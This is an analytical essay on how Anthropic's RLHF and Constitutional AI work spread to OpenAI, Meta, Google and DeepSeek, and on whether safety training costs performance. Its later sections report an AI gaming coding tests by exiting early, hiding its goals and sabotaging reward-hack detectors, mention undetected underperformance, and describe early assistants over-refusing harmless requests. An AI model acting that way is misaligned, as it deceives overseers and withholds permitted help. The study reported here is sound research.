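ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT in ways that resemble Anthropic's work, but each difference has another possible source. ChatGPT held conversations, as Anthropic's assistants did, but so did LaMDA, which Google had also trained for safety. OpenAI also repeated the cycle of collecting human comparisons of responses and training on them several times. Anthropic had shown the value of this, but "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had already reported that fresh feedback during training improves results, and the InstructGPT paper also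 described repeating the cycle.

If OpenAI borrowed anything from Anthropic for ChatGPT, it was most likely the training to refuse harmful requests. When training InstructGPT, OpenAI put helpfulness first and left the difficult decisions about harmful requests to later work. Eight months later, ChatGPT declined many inappropriate requests. In between, Anthropic had published a detailed account of how to train for harmlessness and how the attempt can go wrong. Some of the people who built ChatGPT knew that account. Jacob Hilton and Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper, and both are named in the acknowledgements of OpenAI's launch post. This doesn't prove that they used the opportunity to borrow from it. The post cites nothing by Anthropic, but its list of references is short.

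If OpenAI did borrow here, it borrowed a safety feature. Even that would have had commercial value, because a chatbot that rarely embarrasses its maker is easier to release to the public.

### The rush to release

Anthropic's clearest effect on ChatGPT may have been on its release date. In a June 2026 Reuters story republished by Inside Retail, four people familiar with the matter said rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. Sam Altman then told his staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible, and they released ChatGPT about two weeks later. OpenAI already had a "super-assistant" project, and its co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. The company had at one point considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

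Earlier reports partly agree. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, from the months after the launch, reported that some OpenAI executives feared rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was out, and hoped that releasing an older model early would bring in useful feedback. A Forbes article of February 2023, which Willison (2025) quotes, instead reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in favour of more specialised tools, and returned to it in November 2022 after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Greg Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been especially taken with the chatbot.

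These accounts are compatible, since a company can have several reasons for one decision. The Reuters version names Anthropic and rests on four sources, but they spoke more than three years later, when the rivalry between the two companies was itself in the news. The 2023 report is closer to the events and mentions rivals only in general terms.

If the Reuters account is right, Anthropic's influence had little to do with published research. Anthropic had held Claude back, at least partly to avoid adding to the race, but a rumour about Claude still led OpenAI to launch a chatbot sooner. OpenAI had planned to launch in March 2023, so the rumour probably brought the date forward by no more than about four months, unless OpenAI would have delayed again. The effect on the industry could have been larger, because ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and those months came early in it. But the investment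 followed from ChatGPT's popularity, which depended on OpenAI's model, its free and simple interface, and RLHF. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, and the critic Oliver Habryka have had a long dispute over how much RLHF contributed.

### Who used Anthropic's work

Meta is the best-documented outside user of Anthropic's comparison data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of openly available models, lists 122,387 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 43,966 from its harmlessness data. Meta initially trained its reward models on public datasets while its own workers were still collecting comparisons. It later trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness data and its own safety data. It trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons, mixed with samples from its safety data and the public datasets.

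Meta, a competitor, trained the reward models for a major model on Anthropic's data and then let outsiders download and build on that model. This is direct evidence of spillover through copying. It is also evidence of a safety benefit, since Meta made the fullest use of the harmlessness comparisons. The helpfulness data mattered mainly at the beginning, as a substitute until Meta had comparisons of its own models' answers, which its reward models would have to judge. Without Anthropic's release, Meta would probably have started more slowly or relied more on other public datasets. Meta's report does not measure how much time the data saved or how much it improved the model.

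Other evidence is weaker. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Anthropic Helpfulness and Harmlessness (HH) dataset*, a library record for data from their own research, describe the dataset as commonly used to train helpful and harmless chatbots. AIKosh, the Indian government's AI data portal, still listed it in August 2026 as *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, though that copy had only three downloads. Researchers evidently still know the dataset, but neither record links it to a commercial product.

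Anthropic itself used RLHF heavily. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that the company used the same process to train purely helpful assistants, which were the starting point for its next method. This supports Anthropic's claim that RLHF was a foundation for later safety research.

### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

Training on preferences remains common, but it is now one part of a longer process, and some developers have made useful chat models without it. *TuCo* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning affects individual answers, reports that Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma learned from preference data as well as example answers. Two other open models in the study, Mistral and Vicuna, learned only to follow instructions. The preferences need not come from people, since one version of Gemma learned from synthetic comparisons.

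Leading companies publish few details of how they train their current models, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much they still rely on human comparisons. These comparisons have, however, become less central to gains in ability. Much recent progress has come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass tests. According to the Reuters story, Amodei moved Anthropic researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

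Checkable tasks avoid a weakness that both companies noticed in 2022. OpenAI wrote that its reinforcement training had no source of truth, and that ChatGPT was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Bai and colleagues found that their workers often chose answers containing web links that did not work. Human preferences still matter for qualities that no program can verify, such as tone, tact and the handling of sensitive requests. But Bai's team warned that human feedback would stop working properly once a model's errors became too subtle for people to notice. Anthropic expected much stronger models, so it had a reason to look for alternatives to human judges.

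## Constitutional AI and the replacement of human labels

In December 2022, eight months after its main paper on RLHF, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, named after the short list of written principles, or constitution, that guides the AI judge. The paper gives several motives for the work. Anthropic's researchers wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and they wanted an assistant that stopped dodging sensitive questions. They also hoped to write their training goals in a form people could read, and to change those goals without collecting new human labels each time, which any developer would welcome whatever its view of safety.

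### Criticism and revision

The process starts with an assistant trained by RLHF only to be helpful, which will assist with almost anything. Suppose a user asks it how to secretly read a partner's private messages, and it recommends a hidden monitoring app. The training program then prompts the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The model writes that secret monitoring invades the partner's privacy and may be a crime. The program then prompts it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against spying and suggests talking to the partner.

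Each principle in this phase pairs an instruction to criticise a response with an instruction to rewrite it. The team wrote 16 principles, and the program drew one at random for each of four rounds of revision. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones improved the response only slightly. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without criticising them first. The team kept the criticisms because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, though inaccurate criticisms are poor evidence of that reasoning.

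Next, the team fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers from all four rounds, so that it learned to give the revised kind of answer on the first attempt. They mixed in the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests to keep the new model useful.

### Comparisons made by a model

In the second phase, the new model writes two answers to the request about private messages. In answer A, it explains why secret monitoring is wrong and offers help with the conversation. In answer B, it says only that it cannot discuss the subject. A separate feedback model reads the exchange, both answers and a principle. Under one real principle, it judges which answer is less harmful and chooses what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

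The feedback model replies with a letter, and the program records how probable it considered each one. If it gave A 60% and B 20%, with the rest spread over other tokens, the program rescales the two figures to 75% and 25%. The reward model then learns from this comparison much as it would from a human one. With *p* for the probability that A is better and *d* for A's score minus B's, its loss is

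*loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)*

The loss is smallest when *σ(d)* equals *p*, so a *p* of 75% gives a score difference *d* of 1.1. With an all-or-nothing label, *p* is 1 and the loss keeps falling as *d* grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The team got much better results with probabilities than with all-or-nothing labels.

Anthropic's researchers also had the feedback model reason in writing before it chose between two responses. This improved its judgment but pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, a 98% judgment would train the preference model to score the two responses 3.9 apart, compared with 0.4 at the 60% limit, and the finished assistants gave more extreme answers.

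The last step is the same reinforcement learning as in RLHF. Too much of it made the assistant harsh towards users or led it to add stock phrases assuring them they were valued and cared for.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" states in its abstract that a list of rules or principles provides "the only human oversight". This is true only of the harmlessness labels, since people still supplied a great deal of other data.

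| Training data | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Prompts asking for ordinary help | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |

People therefore made about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. They had also trained the helpful assistant that wrote the first answers, and written the principles and worked examples shown to the models. The team expected that developers could remove the human labels for helpfulness too, but left that to later work.

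### Results against RLHF

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better answers, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, assistants trained on AI judgments were less harmful than those trained on human feedback. In a plain-language brief, Anthropic (2023) called this a win-win, saying the assistant was both more helpful and more harmless than one trained by standard RLHF.

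The test favoured the new method, however. Anthropic told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but it had trained the RLHF assistant on older comparisons, which workers made without that instruction and which often rewarded evasion. Part of the RLHF assistant's lower score therefore reflects the change in instructions. Training an RLHF assistant on human labels collected under the new instruction would have separated the effect of the AI judge from the effect of clearer instructions, but the team did not do this.

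The team also scored answers individually instead of comparing them directly. They trained a model to predict the harmfulness score, from 0 to 4, that people would give a conversation, and used it to score answers to 64 hostile prompts. Assistants trained for harmlessness became less harmful during training whether the labels came from people or a model. These results show that AI judgments can replace human labels for harmlessness, but are weaker evidence that a model judges better than people do.

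### Gains for safety

The clearest safety gain was fewer evasive refusals. The assistant trained with Constitutional AI almost always engaged with a hostile request and explained its objections. This matters for safety because red-teaming reveals little about an assistant that refuses everything. Customers also dislike needless refusals, so the same change improved the product.

Written principles also have a less commercial benefit, which is that critics can read all 16 and object to specific ones. Nobody can work out what a model will learn by reading tens of thousands of human comparisons. The team acknowledged that it chose the principles in an ad hoc way and thought a wider group should develop future ones. Publishing the principles also does not show how the feedback model interprets a word such as "harmful".

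AI judgments can also weaken oversight. The researchers warned that developers who needed less human feedback might release models that people had not thoroughly tested or observed. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic expected further work on methods like Constitutional AI to make a lot of progress if alignment proved only moderately hard. For harder cases, it thought mechanistic interpretability might be the most promising approach.

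### Cheap feedback as a general method

The principles used in the second phase do not have to concern harm. A developer can ask the feedback model which answer is clearer or more useful and train on its replies. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" suggests that the same process could change a model's writing style, tone or personality, and acknowledges that it would also make harmful systems easier to train.

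In general, Constitutional AI lets a company's supply of judgments grow with computing power instead of with the number of people it can hire. Anthropic was referring to this when it listed "Constitutional AI reducing our dependence on human feedback" among the feedback loops that could speed up AI.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) then ran a test that Anthropic's paper had lacked. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, they trained models on the same tasks with either human labels or labels from a language model, and compared both with the model before reinforcement learning. Training with a language model's labels is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They credited Anthropic with the first effort to explore RLAIF and used Anthropic's published comparisons for two of their three tasks.

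| Training | Summaries preferred to baseline's | Helpful answers preferred to baseline's | Answers rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 64% |
| Human feedback | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI feedback | 71% | 63% | 88% |

Two of these tasks measure general usefulness and one measures safety. On the general tasks, the small differences between human and AI feedback were not statistically significant. Both methods produced longer summaries, which raters tend to favour. Correcting for length lowered the preference rates for summaries to 61% and 59%.

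AI feedback did better on harmlessness. This result supports Anthropic's method more strongly than Anthropic's own test does, because raters judged each answer separately as harmless or harmful, so the advantage did not depend on an instruction to penalise evasion.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a comparison costs $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from a model. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's study would cost about $122,000 from people and $11,000 from a model. These totals are rough because the prices are for judging summaries in 2023, but the saving is tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Speed probably matters more, because a team that changes its goal can relabel everything by rerunning a program, without briefing a new group of workers.

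More capable models also produce better labels. When judging summaries, Google's largest labelling model agreed with human preferences 78% of the time and its smallest 63%. People agreed with one another about 73 to 77% of the time. Anthropic also found that more capable models were better at identifying harm. Advances in capabilities therefore improve this safety method, which in turn provides better training signals for the next model.

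Lee and colleagues also showed part of that loop with a single model. They dropped the reward model and had a language model score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. On the helpfulness task, this judge was an exact copy of the model as it was before that training began. Raters preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 66% of the time, so the model had improved by learning from its own judgments.

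AI judges are an imperfect substitute for people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls Constitutional AI an influential example of AI feedback and notes that such feedback inherits many of RLHF's problems. A judge's bias can spread at great scale, passing into every model trained on its labels.

### DeepSeek's account

The Google study was an experiment on small models. It shows that a competitor tested and extended the method, but not that Google used it in a product. *Gemini* (2023), the report on Google's first Gemini models, lists Anthropic's paper in its references, so Google's model builders knew of the method.

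*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a major model with 671 billion parameters and openly available weights. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek could often check answers by rule. For open-ended questions, it used what it called "the constitutional AI approach", citing Anthropic's paper. DeepSeek used the model's own votes on the quality of answers as feedback for its training.

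DeepSeek used constitutional AI mainly to improve general performance. It reported a significant improvement in subjective evaluations and did not mention harmful requests when discussing the method. It hoped that turning varied information into rewards would help language models improve themselves. The approach it describes is closest to the second phase of Anthropic's method, in which a model judges answers, and it used "constitutional" loosely for any extra guidance given to the judge.

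DeepSeek tested the judge on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two answers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0% alone and 89.6% when it combined six votes, while the best version of Claude in the comparison scored 88.7%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended conversation, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0, compared with 50.5 for its predecessor and 52.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report does not show how much of the gain over its predecessor came from AI feedback, and DeepSeek had changed much else between the two models. The judge in the conversation test was also a language model, which may favour a model trained to score well with such judges.

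DeepSeek's report is therefore good evidence of spillover through copying, because a competitor named Anthropic's method, used it in a leading open model and valued it for making the model better at general tasks. The size of the effect is unknown.

### Written rubrics in 2025 and 2026

No program can check a research report or a piece of medical advice as it can a sum. Many researchers now use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a model applies to each answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* as

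*r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ*

Each *s* is the judge's score on one criterion, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. A rubric might give a weight of 5 to naming the interaction, 3 to saying when to see a doctor and 1 to brevity. An answer that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and fails the third scores 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5 out of 9.

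A constitution applies the same principles to every request, whereas a rubric can be specific to one question. Shan and Shao treat them as the same kind of object, differing in level of detail, and credit Constitutional AI with pioneering the use of explicit principles to guide AI feedback. They made this classification afterwards, so it does not prove that every team using rubrics took the idea from Anthropic.

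Most of the rubric work is meant to improve general performance. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the rubric from a question and a reference answer. It sorts the criteria into essential facts or safety checks, important reasoning, optional style and common pitfalls. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies rubrics to an agent that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. A judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. For the idea of rubrics, *DR Tulu* cites two papers from 2025, neither from Anthropic.

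DeepSeek continued in the same direction with *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), in which a judge model writes its own criteria for each query before scoring the answers. Combining 32 of its judgments raised its average score on four tests of judging from 69.9 to 71.0, so a developer can get slightly better feedback by using more computing power.

*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) credits Anthropic and describes its work as a step towards automatically deriving a constitution of bad reasoning habits from data and using it to train a reward model. A method first used to discourage harmful answers thus became a way to discourage reasoning mistakes, which is capabilities research by Anthropic's own definition.

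Other researchers have kept the safety purpose. Shan and Shao group OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment (2024) with Constitutional AI because both apply fixed principles to all requests. They also list Rule Based Rewards (2024), which rewards a model for following written safety rules. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) splits a constitution into separate behaviours that a judge can score, and tests the scoring on answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. It leaves out deliberate underperformance because nobody can detect that from one answer without knowing what the model can do. A judge of single answers is much better suited to spotting an omitted fact. Leaving out underperformance is a serious gap, since a model hiding its abilities is among the dangers that most worry alignment researchers.

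These papers document an active research field, but they do not show how much the leading companies' current products depend on rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes Constitutional AI as one of several uses of AI feedback, alongside automated evaluation and rubric rewards for tasks without checkable answers.

### Earlier and parallel work

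Anthropic's claim to have been first is weakest for the phase in which the model criticises and revises its own answers. Its paper calls the methods of three earlier or concurrent projects "very similar". One of them was OpenAI's work on models that criticise their own answers, published six months before Constitutional AI. DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot from September 2022, had already divided harmlessness into separate written rules, though people judged whether the model had broken them. Maja Trebacz, who worked on Sparrow, commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper.

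Training a reward model on AI comparisons is more plausibly new, and Lee and colleagues accept that it was. But they also cite related work on rewards generated by language models, including a 2022 paper by Kwon and colleagues. In October 2022, Google researchers had published a study of language models that improve by training on their own answers, which Anthropic's paper also cites.

Rivals therefore had most of what they needed to develop AI feedback by the end of 2022. They also had a strong reason to do so, since human labels were slow to collect and cost about ten times as much as AI labels. Another laboratory would probably have developed the method within a year or so without Anthropic. Anthropic's more distinctive contribution was the constitution, a written, public statement of what the AI judge should reward. DeepSeek borrowed the name but valued the automatic judge most.

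## Does safety training cost performance or add to it?

DeepSeek used AI feedback to make its model better in general. Training a model to be safer could have the opposite effect, because it changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else. Researchers call a loss of performance from such training an alignment tax or safety tax, and Anthropic calls a gain an alignment bonus. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

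*tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)*

where *Φ* is the model's score on a set of general tests. A negative tax is a bonus.

The answer depends on how performance is measured. Benchmark scores are based on how many test questions a model gets right, and user preference on which of two answers people like better. Commercial value is what customers will pay, less the cost of training and running the model. One measure can improve while another gets worse. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, although InstructGPT was worse at translating French.

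The same team came closest to measuring commercial value. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop-days of computing, under 2% of what GPT-3 had taken. The team, who were OpenAI's own alignment researchers, concluded that aligning existing models was at the time more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had.

### Anthropic's results by model size

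Bai and colleagues tested how RLHF affected general ability in models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Each test had a zero-shot version, which gave the model only the question, and a few-shot version, which included some solved examples before the question.

Small models scored lower on a wide variety of tests, which the team called "severe alignment taxes". The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on the zero-shot tests, except for the trivia test TriviaQA, and stayed level on the few-shot tests. The paper shows these results in graphs without a table of scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to state exactly.

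RLHF raised scores only on the version without solved examples. If it had added knowledge, scores should have risen on both versions. Solved examples show a model what sort of answer the tester wants, so RLHF probably helped the model work this out without them.

The coding results fit this explanation. Anthropic's researchers took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them conversational RLHF, with almost no code in the human comparisons. They then tested the models on HumanEval, in which a model completes a function from its description and a computer runs the result. RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. The largest model's gain held whether it had one attempt at each problem or 100.

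But the team called the gains modest, and found that putting a couple of coding examples in the prompt improved the original model more than RLHF did. When the prompt contained faulty code, the RLHF models did no better than the originals. These results are good evidence that RLHF did not damage coding ability in large models, but weak evidence that it improved that ability, since adding examples to the prompt helped more.

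The researchers suggested that size matters because larger models forget less of what they know when developers train them further. Another possible reason they gave is that the human comparisons came almost entirely from 52-billion-parameter models and may have suited models of that size best. They found one remaining drawback. On answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, RLHF made models better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones but worse at predicting the text itself, the task they had learned in pretraining.

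Bai's team asked whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models, and their answer was "an almost-categorical no", which is fair for the tests they ran. They also warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. Askell and colleagues had already reported that the benefits of simple alignment methods grew with model size. Both points support Anthropic's argument that some safety research needs large models. However, the performance gain from alignment training appeared at 13 billion parameters, when GPT-3 already had 175 billion, so researchers could have discovered it using a model well behind the frontier.

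### Losses in InstructGPT

A month earlier, OpenAI had found an alignment tax in a model more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest. The scores below are for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter models, tested with solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
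| Reading and reasoning about numbers (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results of OpenAI's remedy, which was to keep training the model to predict ordinary text during RLHF. This recovered most of the losses without making people like the answers less. It worked less well when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. The remedy also doubled the training time, so part of the tax remained as extra computation. A much stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not solve the problem.

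Some of the loss may come from style. The two reading tests score how much the model's answer overlaps with a short reference answer, so an assistant that replies with a courteous full sentence loses points even when it is right.

OpenAI's model was larger than Anthropic's, so size alone does not prevent the tax. Refusals cannot account for the losses either, because OpenAI had put helpfulness first in training. The two teams used different tests and training. OpenAI first fine-tuned its model to imitate human-written answers, and this step alone lowered the zero-shot HellaSwag score from 78.1 to 75.3. Anthropic skipped that step, and its large models improved on the same test.

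Later work found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they found was merging models, which means combining their weights into one model, but this only reduced the losses.

### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

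In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score barely changed, from 73.7% before to 74.0% after. Scores rose on about half of the exams and fell on the rest. AP Chemistry rose by 13 points, and AP Microeconomics fell by 13. Many of these exams are short, so a few lucky answers can change a score substantially.

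OpenAI left written answers out of the comparison because the way it collected them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. That was sensible for measuring knowledge, but following instructions is much of what customers pay for, so the exam scores leave out much of RLHF's commercial value.

GPT-4's calibration got worse during post-training, which included RLHF. When the pretrained model gave an answer a 70% probability, it was right about 70% of the time, but after post-training its confidence was a significantly poorer guide to its accuracy. Calibration is a safety property, since people need to know when to distrust a model. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Calibration error averaged 11.5% higher in chat models than in models without chat training.

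Users can recover some of the calibration by asking the model how confident it is. According to *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), the confidence that GPT-4 states in words is much better calibrated than the probabilities it assigns internally. RLHF apparently preserved some of the model's ability to estimate its own uncertainty but made its internal probabilities a less reliable measure of it.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

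The largest losses occur in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. They tried two sets of examples, one in which the model gives the same brief thought every time and refuses at once, and another in which it reasons at length about the request before responding.

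| Stage | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on brief refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned safety examples | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on brief refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, to below its level before the model learned to reason at length. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its correct answers fell from 12 to four. Training on the reasoned examples lowered the reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

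The table also shows that reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. A developer that improves a model's reasoning but skips safety training can therefore release a less safe model than the one it started with.

Safety training sometimes lowered a model's performance without making it safer. Training another reasoning model, LIMO, on the reasoned examples lowered its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 49.5% to 41.4%. Its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

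The experiment was much cruder than commercial training. The training on brief refusals took ten minutes on eight chips, and the researchers mixed in no mathematics or ordinary requests that might have preserved the model's other behavior. By contrast, DeepSeek trained its own reasoning model, R1, for helpfulness and harmlessness in a stage also meant to refine its reasoning. Huang's team also defined harm broadly, giving a question that asked for a Spanish swear word as an example. The study shows that careless refusal training can greatly reduce a model's performance, but it is a poor guide to how much performance is lost in a leading company's safety training.

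### Why the results differ

Separating helpfulness training from refusal training resolves much of the disagreement. Helpfulness training rewards a model for working out what a person wants and doing it, which most tests also require. Refusal training rewards it for recognising and declining some requests. If every training example ends in a refusal, the training never rewards solving a problem.

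Training on brief refusals is especially harmful to a reasoning model, because its high scores depend on long thinking and the examples train it to stop early. The reasoned examples probably do less harm because they preserve the habit of thinking at length. Data that resembles a model's own writing may also do less damage. One of the three models Huang's team tested was related to the DeepSeek model that wrote the reasoned examples, and its GPQA score fell by only one point. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

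Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Exam scores don't reflect this, because exams contain few questions that a cautious model would refuse. An early version of GPT-4 would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI later rewarded the model for answering harmless requests like this one as well as for refusing dangerous ones. Anthropic's early assistants were also too cautious, and recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

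Larger models handle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. When Bai's team gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training a reward model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. A more capable model is presumably better at telling a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. If so, safety training reduces performance less as models become more capable, and companies with the best models lose the least performance to it.

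### Measurements from 2026

Researchers have recently tried to isolate the performance lost to safety training more carefully. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses the term "safety cost" for usefulness lost on harmless requests, which it separates from lost reasoning ability. In each language, it compares the answers of a model with safety training to those of the same model without it. Without this comparison, a model's poor Swahili might be mistaken for an effect of safety training.

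*SAVeR²* (2026) counts a tax only when a reasoning model scores lower after safety training than before. Its method aims to improve safety without losing general ability. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards behaviour that can be checked automatically.

Other researchers avoid the problem by intervening during pretraining instead of correcting the model afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text about AI behaviour to the pretraining data, which appeared to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper also counts the difficulty of implementing a method as part of the alignment tax, because developers may ignore a technique that preserves test scores but requires them to rebuild their training process.

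Researchers still disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. The 2025 survey on trustworthiness defines it as something safety training "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence depends on how researchers train and test their models, and recommends measuring safety, human preference and usefulness together without assuming a loss. Its position is better supported than the survey's, since the GPT-4 and Anthropic results include cases with no average loss. None of these 2026 studies settles what happens in current Claude models. Anthropic would have to publish scores for the same model before and after each stage of its safety training to settle that.

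### Character training

Anthropic also trains Claude to have a particular character, which makes it especially hard to separate safety from product quality. It first did this with Claude 3, as part of alignment training, according to its June 2024 post "Claude's Character". The method is a version of Constitutional AI. Claude writes messages a user might send that are relevant to a trait, such as curiosity or open-mindedness. It then writes several replies in keeping with the trait and ranks them by how well they fit it. Anthropic trains a reward model on these rankings.

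The safety argument for character training is that a model with good judgement should behave well in situations its developers never foresaw. The commercial benefit is that people enjoy talking to it. Anthropic reported that many users found Claude 3 more engaging. It thought character training might be part of the reason, though it said making Claude engaging had not been the main goal. Both benefits are plausible, but Anthropic has not publicly tested either, and it did not publish a comparison of Claude 3 with and without character training.

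"Open Character Training", a 2025 paper by Sharan Maiya and colleagues, including Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, provides outside evidence for smaller models. They trained three open models to take on eleven different characters, with little or no effect on standard tests of ability. The training also held up better than a simple instruction to play the part when users tried to break the character. One of the characters was malevolent, so the method makes bad characters more stable as well as good ones, and the safety benefit depends on which character the developer chooses.

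Claude's 2026 constitution makes a stronger claim about how character spreads. It favors cultivating judgement over imposing narrow rules, partly because Anthropic thinks a rule can teach a model something unintended about itself. For example, a model that follows a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional subject, even when this does the user no good, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The constitution does not test this claim.

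### Cheating on programming tasks

Anthropic found evidence of a similar kind of spread in a November 2025 study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score without doing the task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end a program early so that the testing software reported success even though the code did not work.

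Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, a result known as emergent misalignment. It reasoned about hiding its real goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. The researchers had chosen documents and tasks that made cheating likely, so the study shows that this can happen in realistic training but not how often it does.

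Anthropic would want to prevent the cheating even if it had no interest in safety, because customers have no use for code that only appears to pass its tests. Prevention also helps safety, because a model that never learns to cheat has less bad behaviour to generalise from.

MacDiarmid's team also tried inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, apparently because it no longer connected cheating with being bad. This remedy benefits safety almost entirely, since it leaves the coding product as unreliable as before, whereas the first remedy had an obvious commercial motive. A third remedy, standard RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned on some programming tasks, so a buyer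 who judged it by chatting would have missed the problem.

### Which safety tests track general ability

Even an accurate measurement of safety can mislead if the test mainly rewards a more capable model. Ren and colleagues, whose *Safetywashing* paper found this problem in two tests of human preference, applied the same method to many others. For each of 26 chat models, the capabilities score is

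*score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂*

where each *z* is the model's standardised result on one of the twelve general tests and each *w* is that test's weight in the first principal component. Scores ran from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

A correlation of 100% would mean that this score and a safety test rank the models in the same order, and −100% would mean that they rank them in opposite orders. The team set up every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model.

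| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
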